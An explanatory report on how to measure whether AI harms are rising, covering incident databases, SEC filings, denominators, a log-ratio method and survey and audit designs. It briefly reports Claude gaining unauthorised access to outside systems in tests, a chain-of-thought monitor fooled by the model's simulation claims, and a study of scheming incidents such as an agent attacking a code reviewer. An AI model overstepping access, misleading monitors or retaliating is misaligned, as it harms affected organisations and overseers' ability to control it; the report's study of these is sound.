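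That assessment is plausible for a tip that nobody read. Outsiders will find it harder to check in the other cases, because Anthropic did not name the organisations involved. Anthropic gave good reasons for this, including the organisations' requests and the risk of exposing weaknesses in their systems. But an editor at a public database can't contact an unnamed organisation, or tell whether the event is already in the database. The Philadelphia case is easier to document because the police made their own statement.

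### Why looking harder finds more

The number of incidents a company finds in its records depends on how thoroughly it searches them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access.

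In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the earlier scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

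| Search | Transcripts | Serious incidents found | Incidents per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Widened search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The number of incidents rose by a third, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500. The July search gives a better idea of the danger in cybersecurity tests with an open internet connection, because the wider search probably included many transcripts in which Claude had no opportunity to do anything similar. A company that wanted to look safe could choose the larger denominator and still report only accurate numbers.

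The wider search is still reassuring about the most serious incidents, because it covered thousands of times as many transcripts without finding any more. But a company will find more incidents if it also counts less severe ones. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, and a month later it reported the false tip and the other unintended actions, which it considered much less severe.

Automated searches can also miss serious incidents. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitoring systems on the three incidents from July. One kind, which examines a model's chain of thought, would have missed the incident that concerned the company most, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this claim as true. Other monitors caught it, so a company's incident count can depend on which monitor it uses.

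Changes made after an incident can also affect later counts. In October, Anthropic turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. If the company finds fewer incidents on real websites over the following months, that may be mainly because its models had fewer chances to cause them.

### What companies tell investors

Most of these disclosures are voluntary, but companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission and can be held liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings give a fuller picture of AI harm.

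Researchers used language models to sort 1,901 incidents and the companies' stated risks into the same 24 categories. Each incident involved a company that had made filings both before and after it. For half the incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as software errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation.

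In their filings, companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. Most of the coverage consists of general warnings, such as that an AI product could give inaccurate answers. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mostly because companies now warn investors about more kinds of risk. The drop is not evidence that they report more of the harm that has occurred.

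Even the warnings depend on how much an incident matters to the company's finances, and an incident can seriously harm someone without affecting the share price. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so for 8 of its 150. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon, especially if AI is not its main business.

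The study also leaves out privately owned companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any of the publicly traded companies except Alphabet, which owns Google.

### Who checks the companies?

AI companies have a commercial interest in how these figures look. OpenAI published its estimates of distress in a post about how much it had improved ChatGPT. It also defined the categories, built the detection system and set the standard for a good reply. Anthropic used one of its models to grade conversations with its other models, and the models could share blind spots. But both companies published voluntarily, and neither set of results is especially flattering. OpenAI's figures meant that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT.

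The greater problem is that outsiders can't see what a company has left out. It may publish the results of one search and keep another private, or publish a percentage once and never update it. In Sharma and colleagues' paper, even the trend over time comes from conversations that users chose to send as feedback. Moderate and severe risks became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why. A change in who sends feedback could explain the increase.

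An outside investigator with access to private records can check some of this. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four incidents from its cybersecurity tests. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

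## When does a rising count mean rising risk?

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's yearly review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor, which collects far more stories, recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

A rise of 55% is small next to the growth in AI use. ChatGPT alone grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December. The count could therefore have risen even if each use of AI had become much safer. Total harm may well have risen in 2025 while harm per use fell.

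The total also combines different trends. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, used a tool from MIT researchers that sorts the database's incidents by type. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports about people's interactions with AI, such as psychosis linked to chatbots, rose. Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. But the fall in discrimination reports is weak evidence that hiring or lending software has become fairer, since journalists may have shifted their attention to chatbots. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* advises readers to treat trends in these data as indicative and to check them against other evidence.

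The database keeps revising its figures for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Editors add some incidents long after they happen, so the most recent year is usually the least complete. A fair comparison would count each year's incidents after the same delay, for example 12 months after the year ended.

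Counting entries by the date they were added is no better. Atherton (2026) reported 148 new entries between May and July 2026, 37% more than the 108 in Atherton's round-up for November 2025 to January 2026. But some of the later entries came from working through older news, including a concentrated set of stories from Kosovo, so the rate of new entries partly reflects how much work the editors have done.

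### When reporting changes

Suppose that H₁ harms occur in the first year and H₂ in the second, and that fractions f₁ and f₂ of them reach a database. Leaving out false reports, the change in the count is:

reports₂ ÷ reports₁ = (f₂ × H₂) ÷ (f₁ × H₁) = (f₂ ÷ f₁) × (H₂ ÷ H₁)

If the reporting fractions f₁ and f₂ are equal, they cancel, whatever their size. If the fraction rises by a quarter and harm stays the same, the count also rises by a quarter. An increase in the reporting fraction from 2% to 3.1%, for example, could explain the whole 55% rise in the AI Incident Database.

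In an unusually clear example of such a change, the US Federal Trade Commission replaced its online fraud reporting form on 22 October 2020. The new form had two steps instead of seven, simpler categories, and a message that reports help protect the community. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, compared complaints in the 60 days before and after the change, allowing for existing trends and the day of the week. Completed online complaints rose by 28%.

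Fraud is very unlikely to have risen by 28% overnight. The number of visitors to the site did not change significantly, but the share who finished the form rose by about seven percentage points. Telephone complaints to the agency didn't rise, and neither did complaints to two other organisations that had kept their old systems.

The new form also changed which frauds people reported. Complaints about telemarketing and impersonation scams, which many people encounter without losing money, increased the most. An analyst who didn't know about the redesign could have concluded that these scams were driving a rise in fraud. Publicity had much less effect than the form. When the agency launched a campaign in March 2021 to encourage reports from poorer communities, online complaints rose by a statistically insignificant 4%.

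Grosz and Raval could measure the effect because the form changed on a known day. Changes in how people report AI harms are usually gradual, as the public learns what a deepfake is or newspapers assign more reporters to AI. This makes them much harder to separate from changes in harm. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

Company reports can jump for similar reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that these numbers grow when a company invests more in detection. Anthropic, for example, reported nothing in 2023, but we can infer little from that about how much material its users uploaded that year. A company that scanned its training data for the first time could report a huge number of old images at once,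 and the national total would rise sharply even though nobody had used AI to make a new one.

A single policy decision can dominate a company's figures. In 2024, OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. These removals accounted for more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* leaves them out of its analysis because including them would have made 2024 look like an exceptionally bad year.

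### Adjusting for attention

One way to allow for changing attention is to compare the number of incidents with the amount of discussion. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) did this for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers didn't intend. It also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction to stop. In one case, a volunteer on a widely used software project rejected code submitted by an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer for "gatekeeping".

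The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, suggested a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A language model narrowed these to 183,420 posts that might concern scheming. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 with a score of at least 5.

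| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with clear evidence | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that might concern scheming | 31,159 | about 53,400 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while posts about possible scheming grew by a factor of 1.7. Incidents per post therefore rose about 2.9 times, so general interest probably doesn't explain the whole rise. This adjustment may even be too strong. If people were discussing scheming more because they were seeing more of it, the adjustment would remove part of the real increase.

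But the researchers had no figure for how much people were using AI agents. If use tripled in the same five months, that could explain the remaining increase without any agent becoming more likely to scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that users may have begun to share better evidence. The second possibility is a serious concern because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. If users started posting fuller screenshots, many cases that would previously have scored 4 would have been counted.

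### When harms stop being news

The reporting fraction can also fall, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that it has for AI failures. News outlets will cover the first chatbot that invents a company's refund policy, but they have little reason to cover the hundredth. A rising count would then understate the growth in harm, and harm could increase even while the count stays level.

This makes falling rates hard to interpret. The same paper, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, compares an index of incidents with an index of use. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose by a factor of 3.8 and the usage index by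 a factor of 19, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

The researchers recalculated the result leaving out each data series in turn, and then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions, so the result doesn't depend on one odd source, but this check can't correct for a bias that several sources share. The ratio rose sharply in the one version that left out both the database and the lawsuits and relied only on company figures, although missing data for 2023 explains part of that rise.

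The estimated change in harm per use depends heavily on which series are compared. Database entries roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so the ratio fell by 91%. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1 times between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so that ratio fell by only about 12%. Fading news coverage would make the first fall look too large, and better detection would make the second look too small. Harm per use probably declined, but these figures can't show whether it fell by a tenth or by nine tenths. Spending is also a poor measure of exposure to the harms that make the news, because a business can spend heavily on AI for software development without deploying a chatbot that could mislead customers.

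### Choosing what to divide by

Even with a complete count of harms, the rate depends on the denominator. Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in healthcare. Analysts could count every model output, including risk scores that no doctor looks at; every decision in which the software made a recommendation and a clinician responded; or every patient encounter in which an AI system was active in any way.

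Suppose AI contributes to 20 injuries a year at a hospital. In the second year, the hospital sets its software to recalculate every patient's risk score twice as often, and nothing else changes.

| Denominator | Number in year one | Injury rate, year one | Injury rate, year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
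| Patient encounters involving AI | 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |

The rate per output has halved, but patients are no safer. The rate per encounter can mislead in the same way. If the hospital introduced AI note-taking in all its clinics, the number of encounters involving AI could increase several-fold, and the rate would fall even if the diagnostic software injured as many people as before.

A rate per decision comes closest to measuring what happens when AI influences care, but most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved it. The number of encounters is easier to estimate from existing data. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and current systems can't trace which of them contributed to an injury. Santoro points out that the choice of denominator also implies a view of who is responsible. A developer would prefer to divide by outputs, which gives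 the lowest rate, while a patient would want to know the risk of a hospital visit.

An overall harm rate can also hide who is at risk. Santoro wants healthcare denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. If a diagnostic tool became safer for most patients and more dangerous for a small group, the overall harm rate could still fall.

Other fields have no usable denominator. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects. For deepfakes, researchers haven't agreed whether to count the files produced, the people who see them or the situations where they could do damage.

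### A method for comparing two years

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate growing danger from growing use without waiting for perfect data. They use a four-part question to define what to count, then estimate both harm (H) and exposure (E) for two periods.

They use the best evidence available for each estimate. Ideally, an official source such as a crash register gives the number directly. Otherwise, they combine partial sources, such as a company's published percentages and estimates of its users. If they can't do that, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, they give no estimate.

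The method measures change with natural logarithms:

exposure trend = ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

harm trend = ln(H₂ ÷ H₁)

harm-per-exposure trend = harm trend − exposure trend = ln[(H₂ ÷ H₁) ÷ (E₂ ÷ E₁)]

On a logarithmic scale, a doubling (+0.69) and a halving (−0.69) are the same size in opposite directions, and no change is 0. Subtracting the exposure trend from the harm trend shows whether harm has grown faster than use. If both have doubled, the result is zero. Dividing the harm trend by the exposure trend would be less reliable, because the result would be unstable when exposure had barely changed.

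The directions of the exposure trend and the harm-per-exposure trend give four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who are still exposed |
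| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the present approach |

These labels describe the direction of change but not its size. If exposure triples while harm per exposure halves, the trajectory is labeled "mitigating" even though total harm rises by 50%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore warn readers to look at the underlying numbers as well.

A constant reporting fraction f cancels here too, since ln(fH₂ ÷ fH₁) = ln(H₂ ÷ H₁). If the fraction changes, it adds ln(f₂ ÷ f₁) to the measured trends in both harm and harm per exposure. A change like the one at the Federal Trade Commission would add ln(1.28), or about 0.25, enough to turn a real fall of 20% in harm per exposure into an apparent rise of 2%. Errors in exposure likewise distort the trend only if their proportion changes over time, so an estimate that is always half the true number leaves the trend unchanged.

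The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 around an estimate of 4 million means the analyst is 95% confident that the true number lies between 2 million and 8 million. A computer then draws many random values for harm and exposure from these ranges and classifies each combination. It counts a draw as unclassifiable if either trend is within 0.05 of zero, meaning a change of less than roughly 5%. A further adjustment moves more weight to "unclassifiable" when a trend rises in some draws and falls in others. The analyst chooses the factors by judgement, so the accuracy of the resulting percentages depends on how well the analyst has judged the possible error in the estimates.

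Under the rule for flat trends, if use of a system stays level while its harm rate doubles, the simulation labels the result "unclassifiable", even though the danger has grown. The label can therefore mean either that nobody knows what is happening or only that exposure hasn't changed much.

Two of the case studies produced a classification:

| | Self-driving cars | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
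| Harm, 2024 | 537 crashes | 2.4 million conversations |
| Harm, 2025 | 1,021 crashes | 4 million conversations |
| Exposure, 2024 | 57 million miles | 4 million conversations |
| Exposure, 2025 | 187 million miles | 12 million conversations |
| Harm trend | +0.64 | +0.51 |
| Exposure trend | +1.19 | +1.10 |
| Harm-per-exposure trend | −0.55 | −0.59 |
| Change in harm per exposure | −42% | −44% |
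| Weight given to "mitigating" | 91% | 59% |

The results look alike, but the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### Self-driving cars

Reported crashes involving self-driving cars in the US nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Miles driven more than tripled, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The crash numbers come from mandatory reports to the federal road safety regulator. Most of the crashes involved property damage rather than injuries.

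The mileage is less certain. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues interpolated between yearly totals from an industry association. For 2025, they started from Waymo, the largest operator, which announced 100 million total miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. They estimated it had reached about 170 million by December. To scale this up to the whole industry, they estimated Waymo's share of all self-driving miles by averaging its 49% share of miles up to May 2025 and its 68% share of crash reports.

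Using a share of crash reports to estimate a share of miles is questionable, because it assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors do. But the estimated crash rate falls with either share. The 49% share alone implies that the industry drove roughly 234 million miles in 2025 and that the crash rate fell by more than half. The 68% share implies about 137 million miles and a fall of about a fifth. The rate would have failed to fall only if the whole industry had driven fewer than 108 million miles, and Waymo alone probably drove more than that.

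A change in reporting rules could also explain some of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The regulator eased the rules in June 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues, who cite the 2023 version, don't adjust for the change. If the true rate had stayed at 9.4 crashes per million miles, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025. Companies reported 1,021 that year, so the new rules would have had to remove around 740 crashes from the count in about half a year.

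Reported crashes per mile therefore probably did fall. Better driving software could explain the drop, but the rate would also fall if companies moved more of their driving to easier roads. Injuries may not have fallen at the same pace, because most reported crashes only damage property.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The chatbot result depends on a much longer chain of assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that weekly users of chatbots in the US grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. To estimate conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, they applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% of users to every chatbot. Then they multiplied these conversations by the share in which the chatbot responded badly:

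exposure = users × 0.15% × number of weeks

harm = exposure × share of bad responses

Dividing the second line by the first leaves only one term:

harm ÷ exposure = share of bad responses

The number of users and the 0.15% cancel out. They affect how many conversations there were and the mix of months within each year, but the finding that chatbots became safer comes almost entirely from the assumed share of bad responses. The researchers based that share on OpenAI's tests of its own models. They assumed that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated that model.

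OpenAI scored those tests itself, on deliberately difficult conversations. The scores are good evidence that the models improved, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT responded badly to ordinary users. If the share of bad responses in everyday use had been 5% in both years, harmful conversations would still have risen from 200,000 to 600,000. Responses also tend to get worse in long conversations, though later models handle these better, and some users may have stayed with older models after the default changed.

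The estimate also assumes that every chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT, whose share of use fell from about 80% to 60%. Suppose 40% of conversations in 2025 were with other chatbots, which still responded badly 60% of the time. The overall share of bad responses would have been about 44% instead of 33%, and harmful conversations would have reached 5.3 million. Harm per conversation would still have fallen by about a quarter. Companion chatbots deserve a separate estimate, because they are popular with teenagers and their makers design them to agree with users.

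The assumption that the share of users at risk stayed constant affects the total more. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is from a single point in time, but the researchers applied it to both 2024 and 2025, when ChatGPT's users changed a great deal. If the share in 2024 was 0.10%, there were about 1.6 million harmful conversations that year, and the increase to 4 million in 2025 was 150% instead of 67%.

The 59% weight on "mitigating" doesn't reflect these problems well. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, even though both use the same estimate of users. Uncertainty in that estimate should cancel out of the result, but the simulation includes it anyway. The most important uncertainty is whether OpenAI's test scores apply to real conversations, and the simulation accounts for it only with a rough factor of 2 around each harm estimate. I trust the direction of the improvement more than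 its size, and I don't put much trust in the 59%.

### Harms that could not be classified

The method works best when harm arises from use that someone records. Criminals don't record their failed attempts at fraud and cyberattacks, so most of the exposure for these harms goes uncounted.

The FBI's figures give some idea of the harm from deepfake investment scams. Complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose by half, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but there is no 2024 figure to compare with the 4,400 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025. Exposure should be measured by how many times scammers approached someone with a deepfake, but nobody knows that number. Security companies report enormous increases, including a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres between 2024 and 2025, but these figures cover other kinds of fraud.

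The choice of denominator could reverse the conclusion. About 96% of US adults use the internet, and that share has barely changed since 2023. Complaints about investment fraud rose by about half per internet user, but they may well have fallen per attempted scam. Mengesha and colleagues guess that exposure grew faster than harm, which would mean people were getting better at recognising these scams. However, they don't consider the evidence good enough to classify the trend.

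It is unclear whether harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies is rising or falling. Verizon, a telecommunications company, publishes a yearly collection of security incidents from its own investigators, police forces, insurers and others. Confirmed data breaches at financial companies with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large companies may reflect changes in who contributed data, and the size of the company was unknown for most breaches.

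Failed attacks are almost absent from these data. In the second period, about 96% of recorded incidents at large financial companies were confirmed breaches. Companies probably deal with unsuccessful attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only when they have lost data, since attackers are very unlikely to succeed that often. The records also don't show which attackers used AI. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers now do, but this removes the distinction they set out to examine.

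Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition present a different difficulty, because the police could record both the harm and the exposure but mostly publish neither. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, too few to show a trend even if they were a constant fraction of the total. For exposure, Mengesha and colleagues used the share of places whose police have the technology. A survey found it in 54 of 268 US cities in 2020, and the researchers extended the earlier trend to estimate 27% in 2024, with a range of 20% to 41%. This share doesn't account for how often police use the technology. Police searches on one commercial system reportedly doubled in a single year, and if existing customers ran all the extra searches, the share would not have changed.

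## What measurements would track the trend reliably?

To find out whether AI is becoming more or less harmful, researchers need to measure the same harm in the same way at least twice, and measure exposure each time. News databases can't do this because journalists and editors keep changing what they look for. Together, five instruments could cover most harms: a repeated survey of victims, a group of institutions that check every case they handle, outside audits of company logs, mandatory reports, and regular studies of how many harms the reports miss.

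### A repeated survey of victims

The best model for a survey of AI harm is the US government's National Crime Victimization Survey, which began in the 1970s. Interviewers return to each household every six months, up to seven times. They begin with short questions about events such as thefts and attacks. Anyone who mentions an event then describes it in detail, and analysts use the description to decide which crime it was, if any.

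In a survey of AI fraud, respondents would answer follow-up questions, including why they suspected AI. Analysts would class AI's role as confirmed, likely or unknown, and publish all three figures. People who say yes by mistake would often have no event to describe. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) used a similar check in a survey of 2,021 US adults. Respondents who said they used Gemini, Copilot or another AI product built into existing services had to say how they had accessed it.

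Regular interviews also reduce errors about when incidents happened, because the interviewer can exclude a scam that the respondent already described last time. But people who take part repeatedly learn that each yes leads to more questions, so interviewers should finish all the opening questions before asking for details. The survey should also include a few decoy questions, such as whether the respondent received a payment from a compensation fund that doesn't exist, to show whether careless answers are becoming more common.

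The main cost is the number of interviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each wave of the survey needs this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 respondents per wave. That assumes a simple random sample, but real surveys have to weight some respondents more than others to match the population, which makes the results less precise. The design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the sample needed, was 1.67 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults from a probability panel. At that value, the survey of AI harm would need about 13,000 people per wave, about ten times Annenberg's sample.

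| Rise to detect | People per wave, simple random sample | People per wave, design effect of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 1,100 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 13,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 131,000 |

False positives make a trend harder to detect even when their rate stays constant. If 1% of people who weren't harmed wrongly report harm in every survey, a rise in the true rate from 1% to 1.5% appears as a rise from about 2% to 2.5%. The difference is still half a point, but the false reports add noise, which increases the sample needed from 13,000 to about 23,000. Follow-up questions that remove most false positives could reduce the number of interviews needed by thousands.

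Interviewing the same people again can also make a change easier to detect if their earlier answers help predict their later ones, as they do for opinions. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points, and comparing each person's two answers gave a confidence interval about a quarter narrower than comparing the two full samples. The gain would be small for most harms. For example, whether someone loses money to a scam in one half of the year is a weak predictor of whether they will in the next.

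People also drop out of surveys that interview them repeatedly. Annenberg kept 93% of its respondents over four months. If a survey kept 93% from each interview to the next, only 65% would reach the seventh. Victims might be more likely than others to leave, so the survey would need to add new households continually and compare their answers with those of long-standing members.

Researchers could cut the cost by adding AI questions to an existing survey. The US crime survey already includes occasional supplements on fraud and identity theft. But a sample of 13,000 people would still be far too small to measure harms that affect one person in 10,000.

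To show what a new law changed, a survey also needs data from before the law took effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a European ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. A survey carried out that month would still provide a baseline from before the ban by asking about the previous six months.

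### Institutions that check every case

When a harm is too rare for a survey, checking the places where victims are likely to go is more efficient. Epidemiologists do this with sentinel sites, such as clinics that check all their patients for a disease. Hospitals, schools, courts and banks could do the same for AI harm.

Suppose 20 hospitals together treat 10,000 people for self-harm each year, and clinicians ask each patient whether they had talked to a chatbot about it beforehand and, with the patient's permission, look at the conversation. If the clinicians find that a chatbot had encouraged 2% of patients to harm themselves one year and 3% the next, the count rises from 200 to 300. Detecting that change requires about 3,800 patients a year, according to the sample size formula, so 10,000 should be enough even if patients at the same hospital resemble one another.

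A general survey would miss almost all cases in which a chatbot encouraged serious self-harm. If one adult in 500 needs hospital treatment for self-harm in a year, and a chatbot encouraged 2% of them, the rate is one adult in 25,000. A survey of 13,000 people would probably not include any of them.

The hospitals could ask patients with unrelated injuries the same questions, which would show how common such conversations are among other people. A difference between the groups wouldn't prove that chatbots cause self-harm, because people in distress have more reason to talk to one. But a year-to-year change in the difference would be a reason to investigate.

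Courts could check filings for invented legal citations, a well-known fault of chatbots. Software can compare every citation with a database of real cases, and the number of filings supplies the denominator. Banks could examine all claims from customers tricked into making a payment, and schools could record whether AI was involved in each case of sexual image abuse.

These sites should also count near misses, separately from harms. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Near misses are common enough that counting them can reveal a change much sooner than counting injuries, provided staff keep applying the same definition.

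The burden is modest because only a few institutions take part, and they can keep the records and send researchers only counts. The greatest weakness is selection, because hospitals that volunteer may have unusual patients or a particular interest in AI. Researchers should therefore invite institutions at random and pay for the staff time. Even then, a school can check only the cases that reach it. A pupil who tells nobody about a fake nude will not be in the school's count, though they might mention it in a survey.

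### Outside audits of company logs

Company logs have a good denominator, but companies' counts of harm change when their monitoring improves. An audit can avoid that problem by sampling unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month and the company's monitor flags 200,000 of them as possibly harmful. Outside auditors draw a random sample from each group and read it:

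| | Conversations | Sample read | Harmful replies found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 99.8 million | 20,000 | 10 | about 50,000 |

The estimate is 150,000 conversations with harmful replies, or 0.15%. Suppose the company improves its monitor, which then flags 260,000 conversations, half of them harmful. The company's count rises by 30%, but if the chatbot is no more dangerous, the auditors will find fewer harmful replies among the unflagged conversations, and their total will still be about 150,000.

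Reading 21,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 1,750 hours, about a year's work for one person. Having two people judge every conversation would double that. The cost is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the result is not very precise. By chance, the auditors could easily have found 5 or 18 harmful replies instead of 10, so the estimate for the unflagged group could be anywhere from about 24,000 to 92,000. Detecting a small change would take a much larger sample or software that helps the auditors choose what to read.

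Privacy is the strongest objection, since the conversations that matter most are often the most intimate. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, reading copies with names removed, and taking away only totals, but people can still be recognisable from what they write. A law would have to set out who may read the conversations and punish anyone who misuses them.

Auditors would need more than a transcript to examine incidents involving AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep detailed logs and show them to investigators on request. It describes an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended changes, and left the machine unusable. Investigators would need the logs to tell whether such an agent had misunderstood its instructions or had never received the error messages that should have stopped it.

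Some European regulators now have the powers that an audit would require. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and to keep relevant data. It can also inspect offices and appoint independent auditors. These powers cover companies that build products, such as chatbots, on their own general-purpose models, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. But the AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, and the regulation doesn't require it to publish how many people use a product or how often it causes harm.

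Audits can't measure harm where logs don't exist. When a developer releases a model for download, known as an open-weight model, anyone can run it on their own computer, and the developer will have no record of the conversations. Companies also delete some logs, often for good privacy reasons. Auditors should report what share of use their sample covers, because a fall in the harm rate could mean that the most harmful uses have moved to systems the audit doesn't cover.

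### What reporting laws cover

Mandatory reports require little from the public and can capture severe events too rare for any sample to capture. But as of December 2026, the main laws require too few reports, and too little information in each, to track most AI harm.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies on paper, but the main rules for high-risk systems are delayed | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
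| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents" |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Same definition as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Same definition as California |

The European timetable for reporting serious incidents is confusing. The 2026 regulation postponed the main obligations to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duty to report serious incidents, Article 73, is in a different chapter, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay is limited to Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement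 for "high-risk AI systems"* says that the reporting duty has applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Under the regulation, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market when that chapter takes effect only if their design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of 2030. Few companies are therefore likely to think they have to report yet, and some older systems may never be covered.

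Even when the duty applies fully, the reports will not be complete. Providers of AI medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under *Article 73*, because injuries go through the existing system for medical devices. Makers of the largest general-purpose models have separate reporting obligations, which the National Law Review lists among those that were not delayed. Someone counting AI injuries in Europe would need to combine reports from all these channels and remove the duplicates. The Act also doesn't require authorities to publish the reports.

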